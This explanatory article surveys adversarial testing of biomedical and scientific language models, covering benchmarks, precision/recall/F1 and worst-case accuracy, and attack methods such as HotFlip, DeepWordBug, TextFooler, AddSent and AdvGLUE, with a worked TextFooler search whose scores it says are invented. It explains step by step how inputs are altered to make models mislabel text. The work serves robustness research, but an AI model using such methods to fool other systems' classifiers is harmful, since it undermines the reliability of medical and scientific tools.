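# Adversarial testing of scientific and biomedical language models

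## Specialised language models and the test sets that rank them

A specialised language model is one trained, or trained further, on text or data from one field, such as medicine or chemistry. People use these models to pick out disease names in research papers, compare statements in patient notes and answer medical questions. Developers usually rank them by their scores on benchmarks, which are public collections of questions or sentences with known answers. The original test set contains the items as first published. A perturbed test set, also called an adversarial test set, is a copy in which researchers have deliberately altered the items to expose errors, for instance by misspelling a drug's name. Researchers compare a model's scores on the two sets and try to work out what any difference means.

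### How developers make a specialised model

A language model is a neural network that learns the patterns of a language by predicting words. In pretraining, developers hide some of the words in a very large body of text and adjust the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions improve. This needs no manual labelling because the hidden words are the correct answers. Further training on field text repeats the process with, for example, medical articles. In fine-tuning, usually the last step, developers adjust the parameters again using labelled examples, which pair inputs with the right outputs for one task.

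BioBERT began as BERT, a general model from 2018 trained on about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, started from BERT's parameters and continued training on biomedical papers from the PubMed index, whose abstracts alone supplied 4.5 billion words. Their longest training run took 23 days on eight graphics processors, while fine-tuning the resulting model to answer questions took less than an hour on one processor.

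BERT-type models process a whole passage at once, using the words on both sides of each word, and produce labels instead of prose. A small output layer turns the network's internal representation of a word or sentence into a choice from a fixed list of labels. SciBERT and BioBERT are both models of this type. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained SciBERT on 1.14 million full papers, 82% of them biomedical and the rest from computer science. They trained its main version from scratch with its own vocabulary. The vocabulary matters because these models use it to split unfamiliar words into fragments. BioBERT, which kept BERT's general vocabulary, splits "Immunoglobulin" into seven fragments, and a single mistyped letter can produce a different set. Still, Beltagy and colleagues attributed most of SciBERT's advantage to the scientific text and only a little to the new vocabulary.

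The other model, Bio-ClinicalBERT, is BioBERT trained further on roughly 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified hospital records. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*.

All three models date from 2019, but the type is not obsolete. *A Survey of Pre-trained Language Models for Processing Scientific Text* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) catalogued more than 110 scientific language models up to September 2023, and most of them are of this type. Researchers still use SciBERT to extract facts from papers, as *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction* (2025) illustrates.

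Generative models instead write out an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word. In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) started from Llama-2, an open general-purpose model, and continued its pretraining on about 48 billion word fragments from medical papers, abstracts and some 46,000 clinical guidelines. They mixed in 1% general text so that the model would not lose what it had already learned. For each benchmark with training questions, they then fine-tuned a separate copy of the resulting model, Meditron, on those questions.

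Google built MedGemma on its open model Gemma 3. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the text-only version, with 27 billion parameters, had no further pretraining on medical text. Google trained it to imitate a larger model's answers to medical questions and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Many of the questions came from the training portions of the benchmarks later used to score it, and another 200,000 were synthetic questions modelled on them. Specialised training can therefore include a good deal of exam practice as well as medical reading, which is one reason to question how far a score carries over to questions in a different form.

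### The tasks and their scores

Named entity recognition is the task of marking the names of things such as diseases and chemicals in a text. Two of the most common original test sets for it consist of PubMed abstracts in which annotators have marked the names. Including the training portions, BC5CDR covers chemicals and diseases in 1,500 abstracts, and NCBI-Disease covers diseases in 793. One BC5CDR sentence contains the words "a case of oral penicillin anaphylaxis is described", where a model should mark "penicillin" as a chemical. A sentence in NCBI-Disease mentions "male pseudohermaphroditism in Denys-Drash syndrome", where the model should mark both conditions.

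Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a poor measure for this task. Most words belong to no name, so a model that marked nothing would be right about most of them. Researchers use two other measures. Precision is the share of the model's marked names that are correct, and recall is the share of the names in the text that the model found. Suppose a text holds ten disease names and a model marks eight, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. F1 combines the two:

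F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is about 67%. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by marking everything or almost nothing.

Lee and colleagues reported a precision of 88.2, a recall of 91.3 and an F1 of 89.7 for BioBERT on NCBI-Disease. They counted a name as correct only if the model marked exactly the right words. Under that rule, a model that marks "Denys-Drash" but leaves out "syndrome" makes two errors, a wrong name and a missed one, so a small mistake at the edge of a name can lower the score as much as a nonsensical answer.

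Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text supports or contradicts another. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) introduced MedNLI, the standard medical test set, which is built from the MIMIC-III notes. Clinicians saw a sentence from a patient's history, the premise, and wrote one statement that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. These are labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction. For example, the premise "She was not able to speak, but appeared to comprehend well" entails the statement "Patient had aphasia". The three labels are equally common, so blind guessing gives an accuracy of about 33%.

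Bio-ClinicalBERT reached 82.7% on MedNLI in 2019, then the best result. However, the model had trained on the same collection of notes from which MedNLI takes its premises, an overlap that Alsentzer and colleagues left in place because they expected its effect to be negligible. The more serious problem is that the wording of the clinicians' statements gives away part of the answer, as Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) found in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*. True statements tend to be generic versions of something specific in the premise, while false ones often contain a negation or describe the patient as healthy. A model can exploit these patterns without comparing the two sentences, and performance fell on a subset that Herlihy and Rudinger had filtered to be difficult.

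*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests question answering with research papers whose titles are questions. The model receives the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe. One title is "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" According to the abstract, atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, followed surgery in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others, so the answer is yes. A model that always answered yes would be 55.2% accurate, so the benchmark also uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. That model's macro-F1 would be only about 24, because it would score zero on "no" and "maybe".

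In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled MedQA from real and mock medical licensing exams. Its English test set has 1,273 questions with four options each. In one question, a 27-year-old man has pain when urinating after unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The correct answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the other options are lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

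Scores on MedQA have climbed steeply. The best system of 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Meditron reached 70.2% in 2023 and MedGemma 27B reached 87.7% in 2025. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 95.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, and 69.1% for MedGemma 1.5, a far smaller specialised model with 4 billion parameters. Scores on PubMedQA have risen less. A single human annotator scored 78.0% under the same conditions as the models, while MedGemma 27B scored 76.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.2%. A score of 90% would therefore be below Gemini 3 Pro's on MedQA, but above the annotator's and both models' on PubMedQA.

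A model's score also depends on how researchers run the test, even when the questions stay the same. Meditron's largest version scored 59.8% on MedQA when given only a few sample questions first, and 65.4% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model reached 70.2% when it wrote out its reasoning five times and researchers scored the majority answer. Google's two reports give MedGemma 27B scores of 87.7% and 85.3% on the same questions. The first figure relied on extra computation at test time, and Google changed its prompts before the second. A comparison between an original test set and its altered copy is fair only if the model, prompt and scoring stay the same.

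### What a perturbed test set adds

A model that scores highly on an old, public benchmark may know the medicine, may pick up on giveaway wording of the kind in MedNLI, or may have seen the test questions during training. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* raises this last possibility, noting that established benchmarks are public and that developers use them often. The score alone does not show which explanation applies, but altering the questions can help.

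A perturbation is one defined alteration of an input, which researchers can make by hand, by rule or with another language model. Deleting one letter from the BC5CDR sentence is enough to make one:

- Original: a case of oral penicillin anaphylaxis is described
- Altered: a case of oral penicilin anaphylaxis is described

Misspelling "penicillin" as "penicilin" preserves the meaning, since any reader still recognises the drug, so the correct output stays the same. A model that marks "penicillin" but misses "penicilin" has a weakness that the original sentence could not reveal. Edits that change the meaning test whether a model fails to change its answer when it should. For example, the MedNLI premise "Aorta is mildly tortuous and calcified" contradicts the statement "the aorta is normal". Changing the premise to "Aorta is neither tortuous nor calcified" removes the contradiction, so a model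 that keeps its old answer is wrong.

The simplest summary of the result is the drop in points, which is the original score minus the perturbed score. A model that goes from 90 to 72 has dropped 18 points. Dividing this by the original score gives the relative drop, which is 20% here. For a model that started at 60, the same 18 points would be a relative drop of 30%.

Some alterations fit neither category neatly. *Green Shielding* (2026) includes a MedQA question about a tired 66-year-old man with an enlarged spleen. In the original, a blood smear shows immature cells with needle-shaped inclusions, a classic sign of acute myeloid leukaemia. The altered copy omits the vital signs, blood counts and smear. The patient still has the same disease, but most of the evidence for it is gone, and a good doctor might well decline to name it. A lower score on such items gives some indication of how a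 model handles missing information, and should not be read as the same kind of failure as an error caused by a typo.

A perturbed test set pairs each altered item with its original, which helps show whether the alteration caused an error. Testing a model on data from another hospital or source is a related exercise, but it lacks these pairs. Bio-ClinicalBERT learned from the intensive care notes of a single institution, and Alsentzer and colleagues warned that care practices differ significantly between institutions. Notes from elsewhere would differ in patients, abbreviations and writing habits all at once, so nobody could tell which difference caused an error. New exam questions raise the same difficulty. MedGemma 27B scored 87.7% on MedQA and 25.7% on the text questions of MedXpertQA, a benchmark that Google had kept out of the model's training. The score of OpenAI's o3, a strong general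 model of the time, also fell, from 93.3% to 54.6%. MedXpertQA is much harder than MedQA, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't show how much of the drop is due to harder questions and how much to the model's fragility.

An attacker can corrupt the text or examples a model learns from, which is often called data poisoning, and the damage may show up later on ordinary questions. A perturbed test set changes only the input a model receives during the test.

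Tests designed to elicit harmful output, such as advice on obtaining prescription drugs without authorisation, measure whether the model responds safely, which often means refusing. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, accordingly classify these tests under safety. They classify reworded and misspelled questions under robustness, together with shifts to new kinds of data.

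Researchers apply the word "adversarial" to all of these, so readers can learn little about a test set from the label. The evaluation of Med-PaLM 2, an earlier medical model from Google, included "adversarial" questions that Wang and colleagues describe as designed to probe the limits of language models. A low score on such questions can show where a model fails, but researchers can't measure a drop in performance without unaltered versions for comparison.

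## How adversarial test sets are built

Researchers build many perturbed test sets by searching for alterations that make a model fail. They start from an item whose correct answer they know, such as a film review labelled "positive". A program proposes altered versions, discards those that break certain rules and submits the rest to a model until the model gets one wrong. The methods differ in what they alter, how strict the rules are and how much information they take from the model.

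### The search procedure

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) breaks 16 published methods down into four interchangeable parts. The transformation proposes changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym or deleting a letter. Constraints reject changes that would make the test unfair, such as a replacement that is the wrong part of speech or a sentence whose meaning has changed too much. The search method determines which changes to try, in what order and in what combinations. The goal function defines what counts as a failure. For a classifier, a model that picks a label from a fixed list, this is usually any wrong label.

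In one of their examples, a BERT-based classifier labelled the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" satisfied the constraints because both words are adjectives and mean much the same thing here. The classifier then labelled the review negative with 100% confidence, which met the goal and ended the search.

Most methods judge meaning using embeddings, which represent each word or sentence as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts used in similar ways. Cosine similarity compares two lists, with 1 for the closest match and values near 0 for unrelated texts. Researchers set a minimum similarity and usually add other checks, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in the same kinds of sentence and can therefore score high.

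Methods also differ in their access to the model. White-box attacks use the model's internal parameters, while black-box attacks use only its answers to submitted text and sometimes its confidence in each answer.

### Worst-case accuracy

Suppose a test set contains n items, where xᵢ is the text of an item and yᵢ is its correct answer. Let S(xᵢ) be the set of all allowed versions of that text, including the original, and let f(x′) be the model's answer to version x′. Then:

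Worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over x′ in S(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the formula takes the minimum, an item counts only if the model gets every allowed version right. When edits change the correct answer, each version needs its own y.

The set S is usually too large to check in full. If five words in a sentence each have ten acceptable synonyms, the sentence has 11⁵, or 161,051, versions, including the original. A model-guided attack tries a small, promising subset of these. It may miss a version that would have caused an error, so the accuracy measured after an attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. When the list of versions is short, such as four wordings of one question, researchers can try them all, and worst-case accuracy equals all-variants accuracy.

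Researchers build a fixed perturbed set by choosing an altered version of each item without checking how the model responds to it, which makes the test milder than an attack that searches for errors. Suppose each item has ten versions and the model fails on one of them. If one version of each item is picked at random, the model scores about 90%. An attack that tries all ten always finds the failure, so the model scores 0%. Score drops from the two kinds of test are not comparable, because a fixed set estimates how often a typical alteration causes an error, while an attack shows whether any allowed alteration does.

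### Distracting sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) ran both kinds of test on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. Their main method, AddSent, adds one misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph and changes nothing else.

Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", AddSent first changes key words, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign", so that the new question is about something else. It then takes a made-up answer, "Central Park", from a prepared list and uses rules to combine the two into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer. Several workers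 edit each sentence, which can leave up to five usable versions. AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks one at random, which makes it a fixed perturbed set.

Across 16 published systems, the average F1 was 75.4 on the original paragraphs, 46.6 with a randomly chosen sentence, and 36.4 with the worst of at most five sentences. Choosing the worst sentence instead of a random one therefore lowered F1 by about 10 more points.

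Jia and Liang also tried a much freer search, AddAny, on four of the systems. It builds a string of ten words, ignoring grammar, by repeatedly swapping in whichever word most lowers the expected score. The resulting gibberish cut the average F1 of the four systems from 75.7 to 6.7. However, the strings worked mainly against the system used in the search. Those built against one system, BiDAF, cut its F1 to 4.8, while a system of a different design scored 58.4 on them. Examples saved from an attack on one model therefore become a fixed test set when reused on other models, and are usually less difficult for them.

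People did far better than the systems. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random added sentence and to 79.5 with the worst one. Jia and Liang attribute most of the larger drop to chance, because if enough groups of people answer and only the worst result counts, somebody is likely to slip. The errors support this explanation, since the answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of the systems' failures but only 27.3% of people's. A search over many versions will also collect accidental errors from any model whose answers vary between runs.

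The systems failed because they treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. Jia and Liang call this overstability, a failure to react to a change that matters. Misspellings and synonyms test for oversensitivity, in which a model reacts to irrelevant changes, and a model can have either fault without the other.

### Changing letters

Misspellings usually leave the meaning intact, but it is hard to find which letters affect the model's output. A 200-character news item written in a 70-symbol alphabet has 13,800 possible single-character substitutions, each needing its own query to test.

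Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided this with a white-box method based on gradients. A model's loss, J, is a number that grows as its output gets further from the correct answer. The gradient gives the rate at which J would change with each part of the input. HotFlip represents every character position as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the letter that is there. Changing letter a to letter b moves the 1, and the estimated increase in the loss is:

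∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

HotFlip runs the model once forwards to get its output and once backwards to get the gradient, which is enough to estimate the effect of every possible substitution. To make several changes at once, it uses beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step and extends each one.

In one HotFlip example, a classifier labeled a news item about Soweto "World" with 57% confidence. After the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labeled it "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When HotFlip could change up to a tenth of the characters, it made this classifier mislabel more than 90% of items, even counting only wrong labels given with at least 90% confidence. Human readers' median accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on the altered texts.

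Testers who can reach a model only through a website cannot compute its gradients. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, presented DeepWordBug, which uses only the model's scores. It estimates how much each word matters, for example by replacing the word with a marker for an unknown word and measuring the change in score. It then misspells the most important words by swapping two characters ("Comptuer" for "Computer"), substituting one ("Computnr"), deleting one ("Compter") or inserting one ("Comnputer").

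Many models of the time looked up whole words in a dictionary, so one wrong letter turned a familiar word into an unknown one. The attack lowered the accuracy of one such model by an average of 68% across eight text datasets. BERT-type models are less prone to this problem because they split unfamiliar words into fragments.

*TextBugger* (2018) combines misspellings with word replacement. It tries five edits on each important word, including inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters and replacing the word with one that has a similar embedding. Deletions and swaps leave the first and last letters in place, which helps keep the word readable. TextBugger keeps the edit that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label, and accepts the final text only if it is similar enough to the original. It has a white-box version that uses gradients and a black-box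 version that uses scores.

### Replacing words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that replaces words with synonyms. It first measures the importance of each word by deleting it:

Importance = confidence in the correct label − confidence after deleting the word

If deleting the word changes the label, the program also adds the increase in confidence for the new, wrong label to the word's importance score. It then skips very common words such as "the" and works through the rest in order of importance. For each word, it collects up to 50 synonyms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and removes those that are a different part of speech or change the meaning of the sentence too much. It submits each remaining candidate to the model. If any candidate changes the label, the program chooses the one that keeps the sentence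 closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, adapted TextFooler to medical text by taking its synonyms from embeddings trained on biomedical papers. They found that biomedical models lost roughly 20 points under attacks of this general kind. In one example, the model must label sentences in an abstract by their role, such as background, methods or results. The sentence begins "The best strategy to protect individuals against meningococcal disease" and ends "is to immunize against multiple serogroups" (types of the bacterium). The correct label is background, but BioBERT chose methods after five words were changed.

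Moradi and Samwald give the two sentences and the labels but not the steps between them. The search below is a reconstruction, and all of its confidence scores are invented.

The program begins by submitting the original sentence, for which BioBERT's confidence is 0.90 for background and 0.05 for methods. It then deletes one word at a time. Without "strategy", the confidence in background is 0.70, so the importance of "strategy" is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. This is the highest value, and the program starts there. The embeddings suggest "approach", "plan" and "strategic". "Strategic" is an adjective, so the program discards it. "Plan" lowers the confidence in background to 0.83 and "approach" lowers it to 0.78. Neither changes the label, and the program keeps "approach". The rest of the search goes as follows:

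| Word, in order of importance | Importance | Replacement | Background after this step | Methods after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strategy | 0.20 | approach | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| meningococcal | 0.17 | none passes the constraints | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| protect | 0.14 | preserve | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| individuals | 0.10 | people | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| disease | 0.08 | illness | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| multiple | 0.05 | several | 0.38 | 0.49 |

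At the last step, suppose that "several" and "numerous" both change the label from "background" to "methods". "Numerous" lowers the confidence in "background" further, to 0.35, but the program chooses "several" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The search then ends, leaving less important words such as "immunize" unchanged. The altered sentence begins "The best approach to preserve people against meningococcal illness". "Preserve" is a clumsy substitute for "protect", but a reader would still see a general statement about vaccination and label it "background".

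The program chose each replacement in this search using BioBERT's scores. Another model would give different scores, so the program might choose other words or need more replacements.

Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on 1,000 short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about a sixth of the words. On a general natural language inference set, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. When they repeated the film-review attack but chose the words to replace at random instead of by importance, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, even though the program still used BERT's outputs to pick the synonyms. Most of the original 74.5-point drop therefore came from targeting the words that most affected BERT's predictions.

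The examples also fooled other models much less often. Jin and colleagues gave BERT altered versions of longer film reviews that had fooled an older type of network, and it still labelled 87.9% of them correctly, compared with 90.9% in its own test on unaltered reviews. The inference examples transferred better, with BERT's accuracy at 59.3% and 67.7% on those made for two other models.

Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on a small network that labelled film reviews with 77.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 2.2% under TextFooler and 23.5% under DeepWordBug, but only to 64.6% under a version of HotFlip that replaces words. Of the three attacks, HotFlip has the most information about the model, so its weak result probably comes from its tighter constraints, which include a limit on the number of words it can change. Ebrahimi and colleagues also had little success when they required replacements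 to be very close in meaning. With one or two word changes, they could fool a classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. Accuracy after an attack is hard to interpret unless researchers also report what the attack was allowed to change.

### Altered items written by people and by language models

Automatic methods are best at small, local changes, but people can make edits that require understanding the whole text, including ones that change the correct answer. In one test set, crowd workers reversed the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible.

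Meaning-changing edits can also mislead people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes everyday problems about cause and effect in which changing one word changes the correct answer. People and language models tended to fail in similar ways. In one problem, the correct answer was that the soup would get "colder", but both people and models gave other answers. A model's low score on these edits is therefore evidence of an unusual weakness only if people score higher on them.

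Language models can generate alterations too. An attack called BERT-Attack uses BERT to predict replacements for an important word that fit the sentence. Larger models can rewrite whole passages. In one test set about conflicting knowledge, a language model first writes a paragraph that reflects what it learned in training. Researchers then observe how the model answers when an altered paragraph contradicts the first.

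Rewriting on this scale can alter more than researchers intend. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared the original and altered texts in the set of film reviews and the set about conflicting knowledge. The crowd workers' edits significantly changed the reviews' length and perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The paragraphs written by a language model differed from the originals on every measure tested for significance, including readability and coherence. If a model does worse on such paragraphs, part of the reason may be their length or style.

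### AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, combined many of these methods in one fixed perturbed set, AdvGLUE. They started from five tasks in GLUE, a standard benchmark of general language understanding, and used 14 attack methods. Some, such as TextFooler and TextBugger, replace words or letters. Others rearrange the sentence or add a distraction, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true" repeated five times. The rest of the material came from people, including sentences that annotators wrote to fool a model.

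Wang and colleagues ran the automatic attacks against three surrogate models, which stand in for the models that other researchers will test later: BERT, a related model called RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models working together. An altered item stayed in the set only if all three got it wrong. Attacks on individual words also had to leave at least 85% of the words unchanged. Five annotators then labelled each remaining item, and it stayed only if at least four of them chose the original label. Together, these filters removed around nine in ten of the automatically generated items. The final test set has 4,978 items, including distractions and human-written examples that did not go through this filtering.

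The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Large) | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA (Large) | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa (Large) | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 (Large) | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| ALBERT (XXLarge) | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa (Large) | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

ELECTRA had the best score on GLUE and the second worst on AdvGLUE, the altered version. It scored half a point higher than DeBERTa on GLUE but 19 points lower on AdvGLUE, so the original scores were a poor guide to which model would do better on the altered benchmark.

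The size of the drops is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues selected items because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa. This disadvantages later versions of those two models and makes the set harder than a random sample of alterations. The average also combines very different tests. DeBERTa was right on 74.9% of the items with typos but only 22.8% of those that annotators had written to fool a model. The annotators' items have no GLUE originals, so part of the overall drop comes from harder questions rather than from alterations.

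### Results on models from 2026

The models in the AdvGLUE table date from 2021 or earlier. Recent models do much better on simple questions but are still not fully consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture. The variants require the same skill as the original, but the correct answer may differ.

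The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in twelfth place, fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

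To calculate the strict score, Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the probability that four answers drawn at random are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The family's score is the product of these probabilities for its four questions. If a model gets 23 of the 24 answers right, three questions get a value of 1 and the question with one error gets 5/15, so the family's score is 33%, while the model's accuracy on a single try is 96%.

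Much of the difference between the two scores comes from requiring 16 right answers in a row, not from altering the questions. The variants were about as hard as the originals, with a gap of at most 4.5 points for any of the top 12 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, had a 93.8% chance of answering a single question correctly four times. If its errors had been independent of question family, its family score would have been 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, but it was 80.5%. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions on which its answers varied.

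Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel had failed it, much as Wang and colleagues used surrogate models, so the questions are not a sample of everyday ones. Of the 18 models in the final test, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the team had not selected the questions against them. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent they would be across the variants.

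Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models had strict scores of 83% to 97%. The models still show some sign of the overstability that Jia and Liang found in 2017. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of attending to the detail that had changed.

Irrelevant information still lowers scores on harder material. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics problems with and without a red herring, a detail that has no bearing on the answer. When the researchers did not ask for an explanation, the red herring lowered average accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%, a relative drop of 21%. The models answered each problem five times, and their answers were about as stable with the red herring as without it, so random variation is unlikely to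 explain the extra errors. Accuracy on the unaltered problems ranged from 27.4% to 83.4% across models, so the average drop may not apply to the best ones.

Difficulty also seems to affect how models handle rewording. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on mathematical theorems stated in several equivalent ways. On a selected set, where accuracy was 86% to 96%, the more accurate models were also more consistent across wordings. That pattern did not hold on 100 harder theorems, where accuracy was 38% to 81% and every model had an inconsistency score of at least 17%. The two most consistent models on the harder theorems were DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both 2025 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning made no systematic difference on the easier set.

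## Misspellings, synonyms and swapped names in biomedical text

Medical text often refers to the same drug or disease in different ways. A nurse might type "Zorfan" for Zofran, a nausea drug, and one doctor may write "stomach neoplasm" where another writes "stomach tumor". A model that recognises only one form can overlook a drug in a patient's record or a disease in a research paper. Researchers first used typos and synonyms to test BERT-type models, and later used swapped drug and disease names to test generative models that answer exam questions.

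### How a model reads a misspelled name

Researchers call the fragments into which a BERT-type model splits unfamiliar words word pieces. El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, compared BERT's general vocabulary with one that they built from hospital notes and biomedical abstracts. The two treat the painkiller paracetamol differently:

- Medical vocabulary: paracetamol
- General vocabulary: para + ce + tam + ol

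If someone misspells "paracetamol" as "paracetmol", the piece "tam" disappears, and a model with the general vocabulary has to represent the end of the word with other pieces. A model with the medical vocabulary can no longer use its single entry for the drug and has to split the misspelled word into pieces. Either way, the model receives a sequence that differs from the one it learned for "paracetamol" and that it may never have seen in training. Moradi and Samwald suggest that this is why misspellings did more damage than synonyms in their tests of biomedical models.

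Lee and colleagues kept the general vocabulary for BioBERT partly because they expected the model to learn new medical words from the pieces that vocabulary splits them into. In a million-word sample of medical text, about 13% of the words were split by the general vocabulary but kept whole by El Boukkouri and colleagues' medical one.

Real typos look much like the ones that researchers generate. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026) analysed 690 misspelled entries from nursing-home records, including "simethacone" for simethicone and "morphin sulfate" for morphine sulfate. Simple rules, such as inserting, deleting or swapping letters, could have produced most of them. About 10% were less typical of such rules, because people had swapped non-adjacent letters or spelled a name as it sounds. The misspellings also clustered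 among rare entries. Of 1,665 entries that each applied to at most 100 patients, 48% were misspelled drug names, while none of 2,138 more common entries were. A test set can therefore contain far too many artificial typos, even if they are realistic in kind.

### Typos and synonyms in named entity recognition

Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, made three fixed, perturbed copies of several test sets for named entity recognition. In the first, they replaced one letter of each medical word with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard, so that "acid" became "avid". In the second, they swapped two adjacent letters ("aicd"). In the third, they replaced each disease or chemical name with the closest term in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links the terms of many medical vocabularies. "Alpha-tocopherol" became "vitamin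 E". If the new name had more words, they adjusted the correct labels to match.

They fine-tuned BioBERT ten times from different random starting points and averaged its F1:

| Test set | Original | Keyboard typos | Swapped letters | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, diseases | 86.3 | 40.7 | 47.3 | 36.6 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 93.7 | 74.5 | 63.5 | 77.0 |
| NCBI-Disease | 88.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 68.3 |
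| BC4CHEMD (chemicals) | 91.9 | 58.5 | 67.5 | 67.8 |

For diseases in BC5CDR, keyboard typos lowered BioBERT's score by 45.6 points, a relative drop of 53%, and synonyms lowered it by 49.7 points, or 58%. For chemicals in the same abstracts, the drops were only 19.2 points (20%) with typos and 16.7 points (18%) with synonyms.

The keyboard typos behind these results affect 36% of all the words in BC5CDR, including many that are not part of any name. One altered sentence begins "Linoleic avid autoxidatiob inh9bitions on all fractjons", which a reader can still work out. Few clinical notes or journal abstracts have an error in every third word, so the drop overestimates the harm from an occasional typo.

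Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, had already run the same kinds of test on two other biomedical BERT models and reported precision and recall separately. With keyboard typos in the disease names, the model trained on PubMed abstracts had a precision of 54.3% and a recall of 27.8%, so it mostly failed by missing names. With synonyms, it had lower precision (33.7%) and higher recall (39.0%), because it marked more terms as disease names but was wrong about most of them.

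The synonyms changed only about 10% of the words in the disease version of BC5CDR, yet they lowered BioBERT's score more than the typos did. Araujo and colleagues point out that the new name for a disease is often longer and looks nothing like the old one, as when "arrhythmia" became "heart conduction disorder". Chemical synonyms often contain the original name, as in "morphine" and "morphine sulfate". Longer names also give a model more chances to get a boundary wrong, which matters under exact-match scoring. A heart conduction disorder is not strictly the same thing as an arrhythmia, but both are diseases, so the correct label for this task stays the same.

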